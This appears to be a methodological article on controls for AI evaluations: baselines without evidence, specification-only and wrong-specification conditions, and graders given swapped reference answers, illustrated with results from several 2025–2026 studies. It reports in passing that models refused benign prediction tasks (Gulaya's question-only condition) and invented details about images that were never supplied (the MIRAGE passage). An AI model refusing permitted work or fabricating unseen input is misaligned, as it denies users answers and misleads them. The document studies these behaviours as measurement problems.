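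Even a large gain does not show that the answerer read the evidence correctly. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the facts that 15 models gave in support of their answers to a subset of 251 questions. Depending on the model, 8% to 57% of correct answers contained an explicit factual error.

### Descriptions of a model's activations

A control can show that a good score has been misinterpreted. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some researchers try to interpret these by passing them to a second model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them. If the verbalizer answers correctly, the answer seems to have come from the first model's activations.

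In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods on questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer, the model that describes the activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained one. In the control, the verbalizer's underlying model received the question and the text that the model being studied had read, but no activations. This input is non-privileged, since anyone studying the model already has the text. A control with only the question would be pointless here, because the question doesn't identify the country.

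| What the second model had | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, read with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, read with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Each score is an average over six kinds of question. Most of the gap between LIT and the control on Ministral comes from questions about which constellation a star belongs to, where LIT scored 0.39 and the control scored 0.67. The scoring rule probably lowered the control's scores, because the answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an untrained model tends to be wordier.

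These results refute the argument that a high score on this benchmark shows access to the first model's knowledge. The verbalizer could still have used the activations, its only source for the name of the country, to recover that name and then supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues confirmed that this is possible by training another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text then averaged 0.64, the same as LIT.

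To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained only the first model on them. Neither method got any answers right. They then trained the verbalizer on the same kind of data, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and accuracy rose to between 0.15 and 0.47. But accuracy was about as high (0.12 to 0.50) when the activations came from a model that had never learned about these people, so the verbalizer was evidently answering from its own training.

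This is good evidence that, with 8-billion-parameter models, the output of the two methods often draws on the verbalizer's own knowledge, but weaker evidence about whether activations can be put into words at all. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38 on the invented people, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read. Li and colleagues still consider verbalization promising and call for tests on facts stored only in the first model.

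### Simulated readers of explanations

Researchers also judge explanations by how much they help an answerer, or simulator, predict another model's outputs. The simulators that Poché and colleagues tested scored above 0.7 on several datasets without any explanation. The text classifier whose outputs they predicted was wrong on half of the test items. To score 0.7, even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct outputs would also have to match 40% of its mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

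Because so much was available from prior knowledge, explanations brought only small gains for three of the four simulators. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern. Poché and colleagues tried lists of concepts that the classifier had learned, lists of influential words, and written reasons. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier of professions, one method described its concept for dentists with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Both led to an average score of 0.712 on the dentists, physicians and surgeons in the test.

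One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator is given "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". It can then no longer classify the text directly, and without examples or explanations it should score no better than chance. Any improvement has to come from the material supplied, but an explanation can improve the score just by revealing which class is which, because the simulator can then classify the texts from prior knowledge again. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that only links Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It outscored every real concept method, even though it contains nothing about how the classifier makes decisions.

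A low baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that the gain over it measures the construct. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the labels, and trusting only methods that beat it. They also suggest using more examples that the classifier gets wrong and tasks that simulators can't already solve. Explanations helped most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse without help. All their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

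### Do models' own explanations help?

Mayne and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with the heart-disease design described earlier. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, drawn from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five predictor models guessed each model's answer to the second case. In the baseline, the predictors saw the first case and the model's answer to it, but not its explanation. Baseline accuracy was between 64% and 75%, and adding the explanation gave normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

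The two studies are compatible. Poché and colleagues mostly used familiar classification tasks, where a simulator can do well by solving the task itself. Their explanations also had to help with new texts. Mayne and colleagues tested each explanation on a case that differed from the original in at most two features, and an explanation should be most useful when the cases are nearly identical.

Better predictions don't prove that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Without explanations, the predictors expected a model's answer to change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Any plausible argument for the original answer might have the same effect.

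Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Model explained | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
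| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Explanations from other models achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. The remaining gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero in every model family. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to self-knowledge. Models that reason before answering may instead have drawn on that reasoning, but the Gemma models showed a difference without reasoning first.

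Hong and Roth's experiments suggest a similar split. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3 8B raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and of predictions about two other models by an average of 18.2 points. But those two models' own reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about them by an average of only 20.3 points, so Llama's reasoning achieved about 90% of that gain.

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor and the baseline. The results of Mayne and colleagues imply normalised gains of 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors and 23% to 24% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A more capable predictor might gain still less. In a further test, the baseline left out the original case and the model's answer to it. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest gain in the main study, then had the highest of the six Qwen models. It nearly always chooses the same class,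 so a predictor that sees one of its answers can guess most of the others, even without an explanation.

A normalised gain of 100% may also be impossible. Qwen 3 32B doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured 35.6% is therefore nearly half of what was possible.

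### When the model abstains instead of guessing

The control assumes that a model without evidence gives its best guess. If the model declines to answer, A₀ no longer measures what it could have got right from prior knowledge. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, ran this kind of control on three sets of claims, which models had to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Qwen3-8B chose "not enough information" for every claim when it saw the claim alone.

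| Dataset | Claim only | With the annotated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 39.1% | 78.8% |
| FEVEROUS | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| SciFact | 83.9% | 67.7% |

The middle column shows only how often "not enough information" was the correct label. Subtracting it would suggest that evidence adds 78 points on FEVEROUS and costs 16 on SciFact. The FEVEROUS figure is too high, since random guessing among three labels would already score about 33%. Chen and Li say that the results don't measure the models' knowledge, because the prompts asked for answers grounded in evidence. Abstaining was the right response to those instructions. (They use the term "evidence gain" for something else, the change in a combined score when new evidence replaces the old and the answers stay the same.)

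The negative figure for SciFact also comes from comparing scores on different items. The control covered 192 pairs of a claim and a scientific abstract, and "not enough information" was the correct answer for 161 of them. Only the other 31 pairs had evidence to supply, and the 67.7% score with evidence matches 21 out of 31. The evidence condition therefore seems to cover only those 31 pairs, on which a model that always abstains would score zero.

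Instead of abstaining, a model may also answer as if it had received the missing input. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply acknowledged the missing image, and every reply that didn't counted as a mirage. In a question-only control, such an answer is easier to use than an abstention because the researcher can score it. But a model that answers as if it had an image may invent details instead of choosing the most likely answer. The wording of the control can therefore change A₀.

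It is safest to tell the model that the material is unavailable and ask it to choose the most likely option even if it is unsure. The evidence condition should contain the same instruction to guess, so that the prompts match. If "not enough information" is one of the labels, the researcher should report results separately for items where that label is correct, because a model can get them right by abstaining.

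Some models will abstain anyway. The report should then give the abstention rate and calculate A₀ twice, first counting abstentions as errors and then giving them the credit that random guessing would earn. With 40 abstentions among 200 four-option items, the second method adds 40 × 0.25 = 10 correct answers, which raises A₀ by 5 percentage points and lowers the evidence gain by the same amount.

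### Dropping known items or subtracting the baseline

After the control, a researcher can either drop the items the answerer got right without the evidence or keep all the items and subtract A₀. Dropping them seems cleaner because every remaining item appears to need the evidence. In the 200-item example, this removes 100 items, and the answerer gets 50 of the remaining 100 right, a score of 50%.

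The normalised gain for the same data is 40%. The two figures have the same denominator, the items that were wrong without the evidence:

score after dropping = b / (items wrong without evidence) = 50/100

normalised gain = (b − c) / (items wrong without evidence) = (50 − 10)/100.

Dropping the known items excludes the 10 cases in which the answerer was right without the evidence but wrong with it, so the resulting score can never be lower than the normalised gain.

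Lucky guesses cause a bigger problem. Suppose the evidence is worthless and the answerer guesses at random among four options in both conditions. It gets about 50 of the 200 items right in the control, and the researcher drops them. With the evidence, it gets about a quarter of the other 150 right, so the evidence seems to have helped with 25% of the items the answerer "didn't know". Subtracting the control accuracy from the accuracy with evidence, both measured on all 200 items, correctly gives a gain of about zero. Rerunning the control on the remaining 150 items would also expose the mistake, because the answerer would again get about a quarter right.

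Dropping items also changes what the test covers. The remaining questions are harder and more obscure than the original set, so the score may not apply to the population described in the written statement of the construct. Answerers also know different items. Dropping the items each answerer knows gives them different tests, while dropping only the items one answerer knows may leave many that the others know.

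Subtraction keeps the population intact but wastes some data, because an item that the answerer already gets right without the evidence can't show a benefit from it, only harm. If A₀ is 95%, this is true of nearly all the items, and the test needs new questions.

For a finished set of questions, the evidence gain should therefore be the main result, along with the four counts from the paired table. Dropping questions makes more sense while someone is still building the test. The builder can run several models without the evidence, several times each, and remove the questions they answer correctly far more often than chance. The builder then needs to run a new control with the final answerer on the remaining questions, because some will have stayed in by luck and others will be ones that only this answerer can get right without the evidence.

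## Running a specification-only control and separating rules from evidence

Many evaluations give the evaluator a specification along with a question and some evidence, and the evaluator may infer its answers from the specification alone. Suppose a shop's policy forbids refunds after 30 days, and an evaluator reads transcripts of the shop's support assistant to answer questions such as "The customer asked for a refund after 40 days. Did the assistant grant it?" If the assistant follows the policy 95% of the time, an evaluator that knows the policy can answer no every time and be right in 95% of cases without reading a transcript.

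To measure how well the evaluator can do this, a specification-only control gives it the question and the specification but withholds the evidence. A high score means the evaluator can deduce what should be true without observing what is true. In the refund example, the answerer gets every ordinary case right and misses every breach of the policy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups (100% and 0%), is 50%, no better than chance.

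### Rules and descriptions

Some specifications are rules that an output should satisfy, like a rubric or the refund policy. An evaluator can deduce from these what a compliant system would do. Other specifications describe the person or system that the questions are about, such as a customer's profile or a model's technical documentation, and let the evaluator deduce what such a person or system usually does.

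A high specification-only score is sometimes the goal. For example, a company may write a profile of a user so that a model can predict what that user would want. In that case, the profile is what is being tested. But if the score is supposed to describe a particular transcript, a high specification-only score may mean that the transcript contributes little to it.

### Four conditions and an interaction

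To separate the two contributions, a researcher can run the evaluator on the same items in four conditions. Here are some invented accuracies:

| | No evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No specification | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Specification | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The evidence adds 0.30 when the evaluator has no specification, but only 0.12 when it has one. Likewise, the specification adds 0.22 alone and 0.04 beyond the evidence. The interaction is the difference between the two evidence gains:

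(0.74 − 0.62) − (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18.

If the two contributions were independent, the score with both sources would be 0.40 + 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.92. The actual score is 0.18 lower because the specification and the evidence partly supply the same answers. Out of 100 items, the evaluator gets 40 right with neither source, 22 more with the specification alone, 30 more with the evidence alone, and only 34 more with both. If extra material never turns a right answer wrong and no item needs both sources, either source is enough for 22 + 30 − 34 = 18 items. Another 12 need the evidence, 4 need the specification, and 26 stay wrong.

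Which evidence gain to report depends on the intended use. If the evaluator will always have the specification, the relevant figure is 0.12, because 0.30 includes 18 answers that the specification already provides. A researcher who wants a single figure for each source can average its two gains, which gives 0.21 for the evidence and 0.13 for the specification. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the total improvement of 0.34.

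The same interaction can also come from interference, where the specification causes the evaluator to answer against good evidence. Adding the specification to the evidence might correct 14 answers and make 10 correct answers wrong, for the same net gain of 4. A researcher can tell overlap from interference by counting the items that were right with the evidence alone and wrong with both. A score ceiling can also produce a negative interaction. If the separate gains were 0.40 and 0.35 from the same starting score of 0.40, the sum would be 1.15, above the maximum score of 1.

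The interaction is less certain than a simple gain because it combines four scores. Its standard error is the standard deviation of (both − specification − evidence + neither) across items, divided by √n. In the pure overlap case, this value is −1 for 18% of the items and 0 for the rest. With 200 items, the standard error is √(0.18 − 0.18²) / √200 = 0.027, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to −0.13. Answers that go from right to wrong would widen the interval.

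Some tasks should have a positive interaction. Suppose the shops in a test have different refund limits, and the grader checks whether the assistant followed its own shop's policy. A refund on day 20 is correct under a 30-day limit and wrong under a 14-day one. If half the items are violations spread evenly over the policies and refund dates, the policy alone and the transcript alone each give about 0.50, and together they might give 0.95. The interaction would then be +0.45. An interaction near zero on such a balanced set would suggest that the grader isn't comparing the output with the rule.

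### Describing fourteen people

The four conditions don't show whether a specification helps because of its content or because any long, structured document changes the model's answers. A wrong-specification control tests this by substituting someone else's specification. Gulaya (2026) ran this control in *Beyond Recall*, along with question-only and specification-only conditions.

Gulaya split 14 public-domain autobiographies in half. Software called Base Layer extracted facts from the first half of each book and turned them into a roughly 5,000-word specification of how the author reasons and behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered 39 questions about each author, based on events in the second half. Five graders compared each answer with the real passage and scored it from 1 to 5.

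| What the answerer had | Mean over 14 authors |
|---|---|
| Question only | 1.89 |
| Question and specification | 2.32 |
| Question and extracted facts | 2.36 |
| Question, specification and facts | 2.44 |

The specification raised the score by 0.43 when used alone but by only 0.08 when added to the facts, an interaction of about −0.35. This overlap is expected, because the software wrote the specification from the facts. Neither the specification nor the facts contained the passage with the answer, so all the conditions tested deduction, which is what the specification is for.

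Gulaya emphasises that the specification achieved 75% of the gain from supplying the whole first half of the book, at about a twenty-fifth of the length. The 75% comes from the nine authors the model knew least about, for whom the specification added 0.68 and the half-book added 0.91. The plain list of facts added 0.80 and was only about 40% longer than the specification, so most of the reduction in length doesn't require a specification.

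The scores are also low in absolute terms. On the graders' scale, 1 means a refusal or an off-topic answer, 2 means a wrong prediction, and 3 means the right domain but the wrong outcome. For the nine least-known authors, supplying the facts and specification raised 55% of the answers by at least one grade. About 60% of those increases were from 1 to 2, mostly because the model stopped refusing and made a wrong prediction instead, so much of the measured gain reflects fewer refusals.

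Gulaya ran the wrong-specification control on 13 of the authors. Compared with the question alone, the scores changed as follows:

| Specification supplied | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The author's own | +0.35 |
| A randomly chosen other author's | +0.15 |
| An author's from a deliberately distant time and culture | −0.25 |

The content evidently matters, but a random stranger's specification still produced 0.15 of the 0.35 gain. One reason is that different people often do the same thing for different reasons. Bernal Díaz, a Spanish conquistador, describes how Cortés refused help while climbing the steps of a temple. When the answerer was given the specification of Sunity Devee, an Indian maharani, it predicted a refusal and attributed it to simplicity and self-discipline. The graders gave this answer 4.60, and gave 4.80 to an answer based on the facts and the correct specification.

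The gap of 0.60 between the correct and the deliberately distant specifications probably overstates the value of correct content. In 61% of 587 responses to a wrong specification, most of them from the random pairing, the model pointed out that the description didn't fit the person. It often then declined to predict, which receives the lowest score. The control therefore measures both whether the model notices the swap and whether the content helps. A specification of someone from the same period and occupation would be harder to recognize as wrong and make a fairer comparison.

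Gulaya develops Base Layer, so the study tests the author's own product. No human graded the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions, answered them and was one of the five graders. The graders mostly ranked answers alike, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.93, but they disagreed about refusals. One honest refusal received scores of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5. A smaller check on three authors used questions written by GPT-5.4 and added two answerers. The specification's effect went in the same direction in seven of the nine combinations of author and answerer.

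### Why gains shrink as baselines rise

Gulaya's main claim is that specifications help most with the people a model knows least about. Across the 14 authors, the gain from facts and specification falls as the question-only score rises, with a slope of −0.96 and an R² of 0.82. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a gain is negatively correlated with its own baseline even when both scores are noise.

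Write X for the baseline and Y for the score with the added material, and suppose they are independent with the same variance σ². The gain is Y − X. Its covariance with X is −σ², because X enters the gain with a minus sign, and its variance is 2σ². The correlation is therefore

−σ² / (σ × √2 σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

An author whose baseline is low by chance will appear to gain, and one whose baseline is high by chance will appear to lose.

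The correlation is even stronger if X varies more than Y, as it does here. The standard deviation is 0.56 for the question-only scores and 0.25 for the scores with facts and specification. For independent scores with these spreads, the expected correlation is −0.56 / √(0.56² + 0.25²) = −0.91. The reported R² of 0.82 also corresponds to a correlation of −0.91.

Gulaya acknowledges in a footnote that most of the −0.96 slope is mechanical, and reports a second regression that predicts the final score instead of the gain. Its slope is +0.04, which is the first slope plus 1. With the facts and specification, the answerer scored about 2.4 regardless of how well it had done without them. If the material had helped everyone equally, the second slope would have been 1.

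The claim is still true in a limited sense, because the less-known authors did gain more. But they gained more because they started lower. Baselines ranged from 1.02 to 2.77, and averages over 39 questions are unlikely to differ that much by chance. The flat line is not evidence that the specification describes the less-known authors any better.

The same problem affects single questions, where chance has a larger effect on scores. Across 546 questions, the rank correlation between baseline score and gain was −0.73. Of the questions with a baseline of 1, the lowest possible score, 94% improved, and none could have got worse. Questions with a baseline of 4 or more fell by 0.99 on average. Some of the rise and some of the fall would occur even if the added material were useless.

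A better test is to sort the authors by their question-only scores on half of the questions and calculate their gains on the other half. A lucky or unlucky baseline on the first half then doesn't affect the gain on the second. Repeating the question-only run would be less useful, because the answerer ran at temperature zero and would mostly give the same answers.

### What a grader needs to see

The usual problem with graders is that the prompt leaves out something the verdict depends on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), from the company Hosho, studied the effect of such omissions on seven public datasets. On one, LLM-AggreFact, three graders judged whether source documents supported 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the document. The best grader without the document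 scored 0.19 below the worst grader with it, even though the most expensive grader, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The claim-only scores were close to 0.5, so prior knowledge and wording were little help in judging claims on this dataset. Adding the source helped less elsewhere, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When Gemini checked translations from English into German and Russian, it found 7 and 11 percentage points fewer errors with the source than without it.

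Kumar and colleagues measured how the source, the requirements and the question each affected a grader's performance on 166 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked errors in answers written from retrieved passages. The requirements were a typed list of what an answer had to satisfy. The researchers ran the grader with every combination of the three and used Shapley values to estimate each one's contribution. The source raised recall, the share of marked errors that the grader found, by 0.322. The requirements mainly reduced false alarms, removing 3.59 reports of nonexistent errors per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither recall nor the number of false alarms.

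The requirements raised recall by 0.015 when the grader had the source and lowered it by 0.107 when the grader didn't.

This analysis is less secure than the LLM-AggreFact result. Kumar and colleagues had predicted an ordering of four factors, the fourth being the type of grader, and they calculated the three-factor values after that prediction failed. Recall also depends on deciding whether a grader's complaint refers to a marked error, a step that LLM-AggreFact does not need. On a larger RAGTruth sample, the source raised recall by 0.263 when a language model made this decision, but lowered it by 0.028 under a strict rule based on quoted text. The strict rule gives credit for quoting the faulty passage even if the complaint is about something else, so it favours graders that quote and flag a lot of text.

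Another dataset, IFEval, consists of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Gemini found 37.5% of the violations when given the response (the evidence) and a list of possible kinds of requirement, but not the actual instruction (the rules). It found 77.9% when given the instruction.

A grader that hasn't seen the rules can make responses worse if a system acts on its reports. In another test, Gemini saw the response and the user's request, but not the requirements. After the evaluated models revised their responses to address Gemini's complaints, the share of satisfied requirements fell by 8.0 percentage points. When the prompt only told the models to revise, the share rose by 5.9 points.

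### Reference answers and wrong documents

Many evaluations give the grader a reference answer, an example of a correct output. Kumar and colleagues compared this with giving it the source, on news summaries and on questions with a single correct answer. These are Gemini's balanced accuracies:

| What the grader had besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
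| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The interaction is negative in both columns, −0.14 for the summaries and −0.22 for the questions, but for different reasons. On the questions, adding the reference to the source still raised the result by 0.05, so the two overlapped. On the summaries, adding the reference lowered the result by 0.15, so it interfered with the source. The share of correct sentences that the grader flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%.

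A likely reason is that an article has many acceptable summaries. The reference may omit a faithful sentence because its writer chose other details, and the grader then treats that sentence as unsupported. This problem doesn't arise when a question has only one correct answer. The reference also has a built-in advantage on such questions, since a correct answer repeats it. Kumar and colleagues ran the reference conditions three times on each dataset and got nearly the same results, but they used one grader and one dataset of each type.

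They also ran an irrelevant-material control, in which the grader received a document belonging to a different item.

| Document supplied (RAGTruth questions) | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Wrong document | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| Correct document | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The wrong document produced about half of the improvement in errors found, although it contained nothing relevant. The grader flagged more text, and some of it happened to contain errors. Measuring only the errors found, without this control, would have made the source seem responsible for all of the improvement. Counting false alarms shows the difference, because they rose with the wrong document and fell with the correct one.

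Even including the question can make a grader less accurate. On the single-answer dataset, removing the question raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790 for a grader that saw neither the source nor the reference. The grader flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The model may have worked out its own answer to the question and rejected anything different, but the wording of the two prompts also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

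Kumar and colleagues wrongly predicted that removing the question would hurt performance. They had written down 83 testable predictions and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. The broad contrasts mostly held, such as the benefit of the source and the harm from the reference summary, but predictions derived from information theory about how much each item would benefit failed. The predictions were recorded in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were made. Still, the number that failed is a good reason to measure the effect of each input on one's own task instead of assuming it.

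### Keeping the instructions equal

As in a question-only control, the conditions should differ only in the material given to the model. Sun and Peng (2026) state a good rule for this in *MagTrace*, where the conditions differ only in the evidence the model receives and how the prompt describes that evidence. MagTrace is an agent that searches the scientific literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its magnetic moments point. On 18 materials, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.548 from memory, 0.676 with the abstracts from one search, and 0.839 as the full agent.

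Sun and Peng also list exceptions to their rule. Only the full agent's prompt said to exclude retracted papers and potentially predatory journals. In every condition, 15% of the score depends on citations, and a cited paper must not be retracted or from a suspicious publisher. Only the full agent therefore had this advice on earning those points. Better citations alone can't explain all of its lead over the single search, because they are worth at most 0.15 and the lead is 0.163. The agent also had up to 16 rounds of work and a tool that applied the scorer's rule for matching magnetic orders. So the lead reflects everything the full agent adds to a single search, and the evidence is only part of that.

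If one condition has both extra evidence and an extra instruction, the difference in scores combines their effects. The easiest solution is to put the instruction in every prompt. For example, a model answering from memory can also follow an instruction to avoid citing retracted papers. If an instruction makes sense only with the evidence, such as "quote the relevant passage before answering", the researcher can run the evidence condition with and without it.

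The same wording can affect conditions differently, as the abstentions in Chen and Li's claim-only control showed. Gulaya always prompted the model for an answer "grounded in their demonstrated patterns". In the question-only condition, 41% of the answers contained some form of refusal, compared with 0.4% when the model had the facts and specification. Here too, asking for a best guess in every condition would have made the comparison fairer.

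### Applying the design to developers' behaviour rules

Several AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used graders to check whether models follow these rules. The study took 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing each one. It kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in all, and collected responses from 16 models. The grader received the rule, examples of following and breaking it, the prompt and the response, then gave a yes-or-no verdict.

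The main measure has each model grade its own outputs against its developer's rules. By this measure, Anthropic's model followed the rules in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The models are several generations old, but the design is still relevant.

Ahmed and colleagues varied the grader and the evaluated model. The main text of *SpecEval* reports no condition that withholds the rule or the response. They did test models on other developers' rules, but this isn't a wrong-specification control, because the grader still saw the rule that each prompt was written to test. The full design would look like this:

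| | Response withheld | Response shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule withheld | Guess whether a model would behave acceptably | Judge the response by the grader's own standards |
| Rule shown | Guess whether a model would follow the rule | Judge whether the response follows the rule (*SpecEval*) |

To calculate accuracy in these conditions, the researchers would need gold labels for a sample of responses. They should also report balanced accuracy, because most responses probably follow the rules.

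Without the response, a grader can't tell the evaluated models apart, so it would give them all the same score on the same prompts. If two models get different scores from one grader on one set of rules, the difference must come from their responses. The same conclusion doesn't hold for the main measure, because each developer's figure involves different rules, different prompts and a different grader. If Claude, without seeing any responses, predicted 80% compliance with Anthropic's rules and Gemini predicted 65% with Google's, the published gap could partly reflect how demanding the rules seem to each grader.

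Withholding the rule would test whether the grader applies it. OpenAI's rules said that refusals should usually be a single sentence. Claude models did poorly on this rule because they explained their refusals at length. A grader without the rule might well have preferred those longer refusals. Another rule told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. The graders failed responses that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues regard these low scores as artificial and attribute them to the rule's wording. The verdicts suggest that the graders were applying the rule and not their own idea of a good response. Whether they were correct depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure compliance with the rule's wording or with its purpose.

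For a wrong-specification control, the researchers could reverse a rule. If the prompt said that refusals should explain their reasons in detail, most verdicts on refusal style should flip. Verdicts that stayed the same would suggest that the grader relies on its own preferences or its memory of the published rules. The researchers would also need to swap the examples of following and breaking the rule, or the prompt would contradict itself.

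The two conditions that withhold the response need few extra grader calls, because they don't depend on the evaluated model and can be run once per prompt. If all 16 models answer all 2,360 prompts, the grader judges 37,760 responses. These two conditions add 2 × 2,360 = 4,720 calls, or 12.5%. Withholding the rule while showing every response would double the original number of calls, but a random sample of responses would be enough to estimate its effect.

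## Testing whether the evaluator follows the evidence when it conflicts with what it knows

A low question-only score shows that an evaluator needs the evidence, but not what it will do when the evidence contradicts what it learned in training, because that conflict arises only on items it already knows.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) pairs questions about dated news events with passages that support a false answer. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 92.0% of questions about events after its training data ended, few of which any tested model could answer without the passage. For questions about earlier events, 78% of which it could answer without the passage, it gave the false answer only 42.7% of the time. Someone who tested it only on the later events would have seen a low score without the passage and wrongly concluded that its answers always follow the passage.

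Lai and Huang count a false answer as an error because they want models to resist misinformation, but the same answer is correct for an evaluator that should report what a document says. The figures also depend on the prompt, which told models to settle conflicts by giving the answer they believed. A different prompt, which gave the passage priority but also asked models to check its reliability, raised the 42.7% to 74.8%. It also cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more often.

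To test for this problem, a researcher replaces the evidence with a version that implies a different verdict and keeps everything else the same. The edit tests described earlier change the output instead. Many of the test items should be ones the evaluator can answer without the evidence, and the evaluator should be tested with both versions of the evidence.

### Swapped reference answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this test on graders that compare an answer with a reference answer. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ) and 452 from FreshQA, then gave each question a second, wrong reference. For a random swap, they used the answer to another question, of the same type where possible, such as another person's name. For a plausible swap, they had GPT-5 write a believable wrong answer.

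GPT-4o then wrote one answer that agrees with the original reference and one that agrees with the swapped reference. Thirteen graders marked both answers against both references. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the random swap changes the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The table shows the correct verdicts, which follow the reference, beside those of two faulty graders.

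| Reference | Answer | Correct verdict | Grader that uses only its own knowledge | Grader that requires the answer to match both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The accuracy gap is the accuracy with original references minus the accuracy with swapped ones. All three graders in the table are 100% accurate with the original references. With the swapped ones, their accuracies are 100%, 0% and 50%, so the gaps are 0, 100 and 50 percentage points.

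Here are some results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns show the swapped accuracy separately for each of its two cases.

| Grader | Original references | Swapped references | True answer rejected (swapped reference) | Matching answer accepted (swapped reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
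| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected the true answer when the reference disagreed, so it was using the reference, but it also rejected most answers that matched a false reference. The claim by Lee, Hwang and colleagues that graders disregard the reference and rely on their own knowledge is therefore only half right for GPT-4o. It behaved like a grader that requires an answer to match both the reference and the truth. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that matched either one. When some references are wrong, a grader like GPT-4o makes scores too low, and one like the small reasoning model makes them too high. The accuracy gap alone can't distinguish them, so a report should give the results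 for all four cases.

Random swaps on SciQ are also an extreme test. Most SciQ answers are ordinary terms rather than names, so a random swap can produce a reference that makes no sense as an answer. Plausible swaps, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland is made of, are probably closer to the mistakes in real answer keys. They produced gaps of 22.0 points for GPT-4o, 19.1 for Qwen-3-30B, 3.5 for its reasoning version and 1.3 for GPT-5.

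### Capability, reasoning and prompts

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that more capable graders still have this problem, and their results support this for larger models. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

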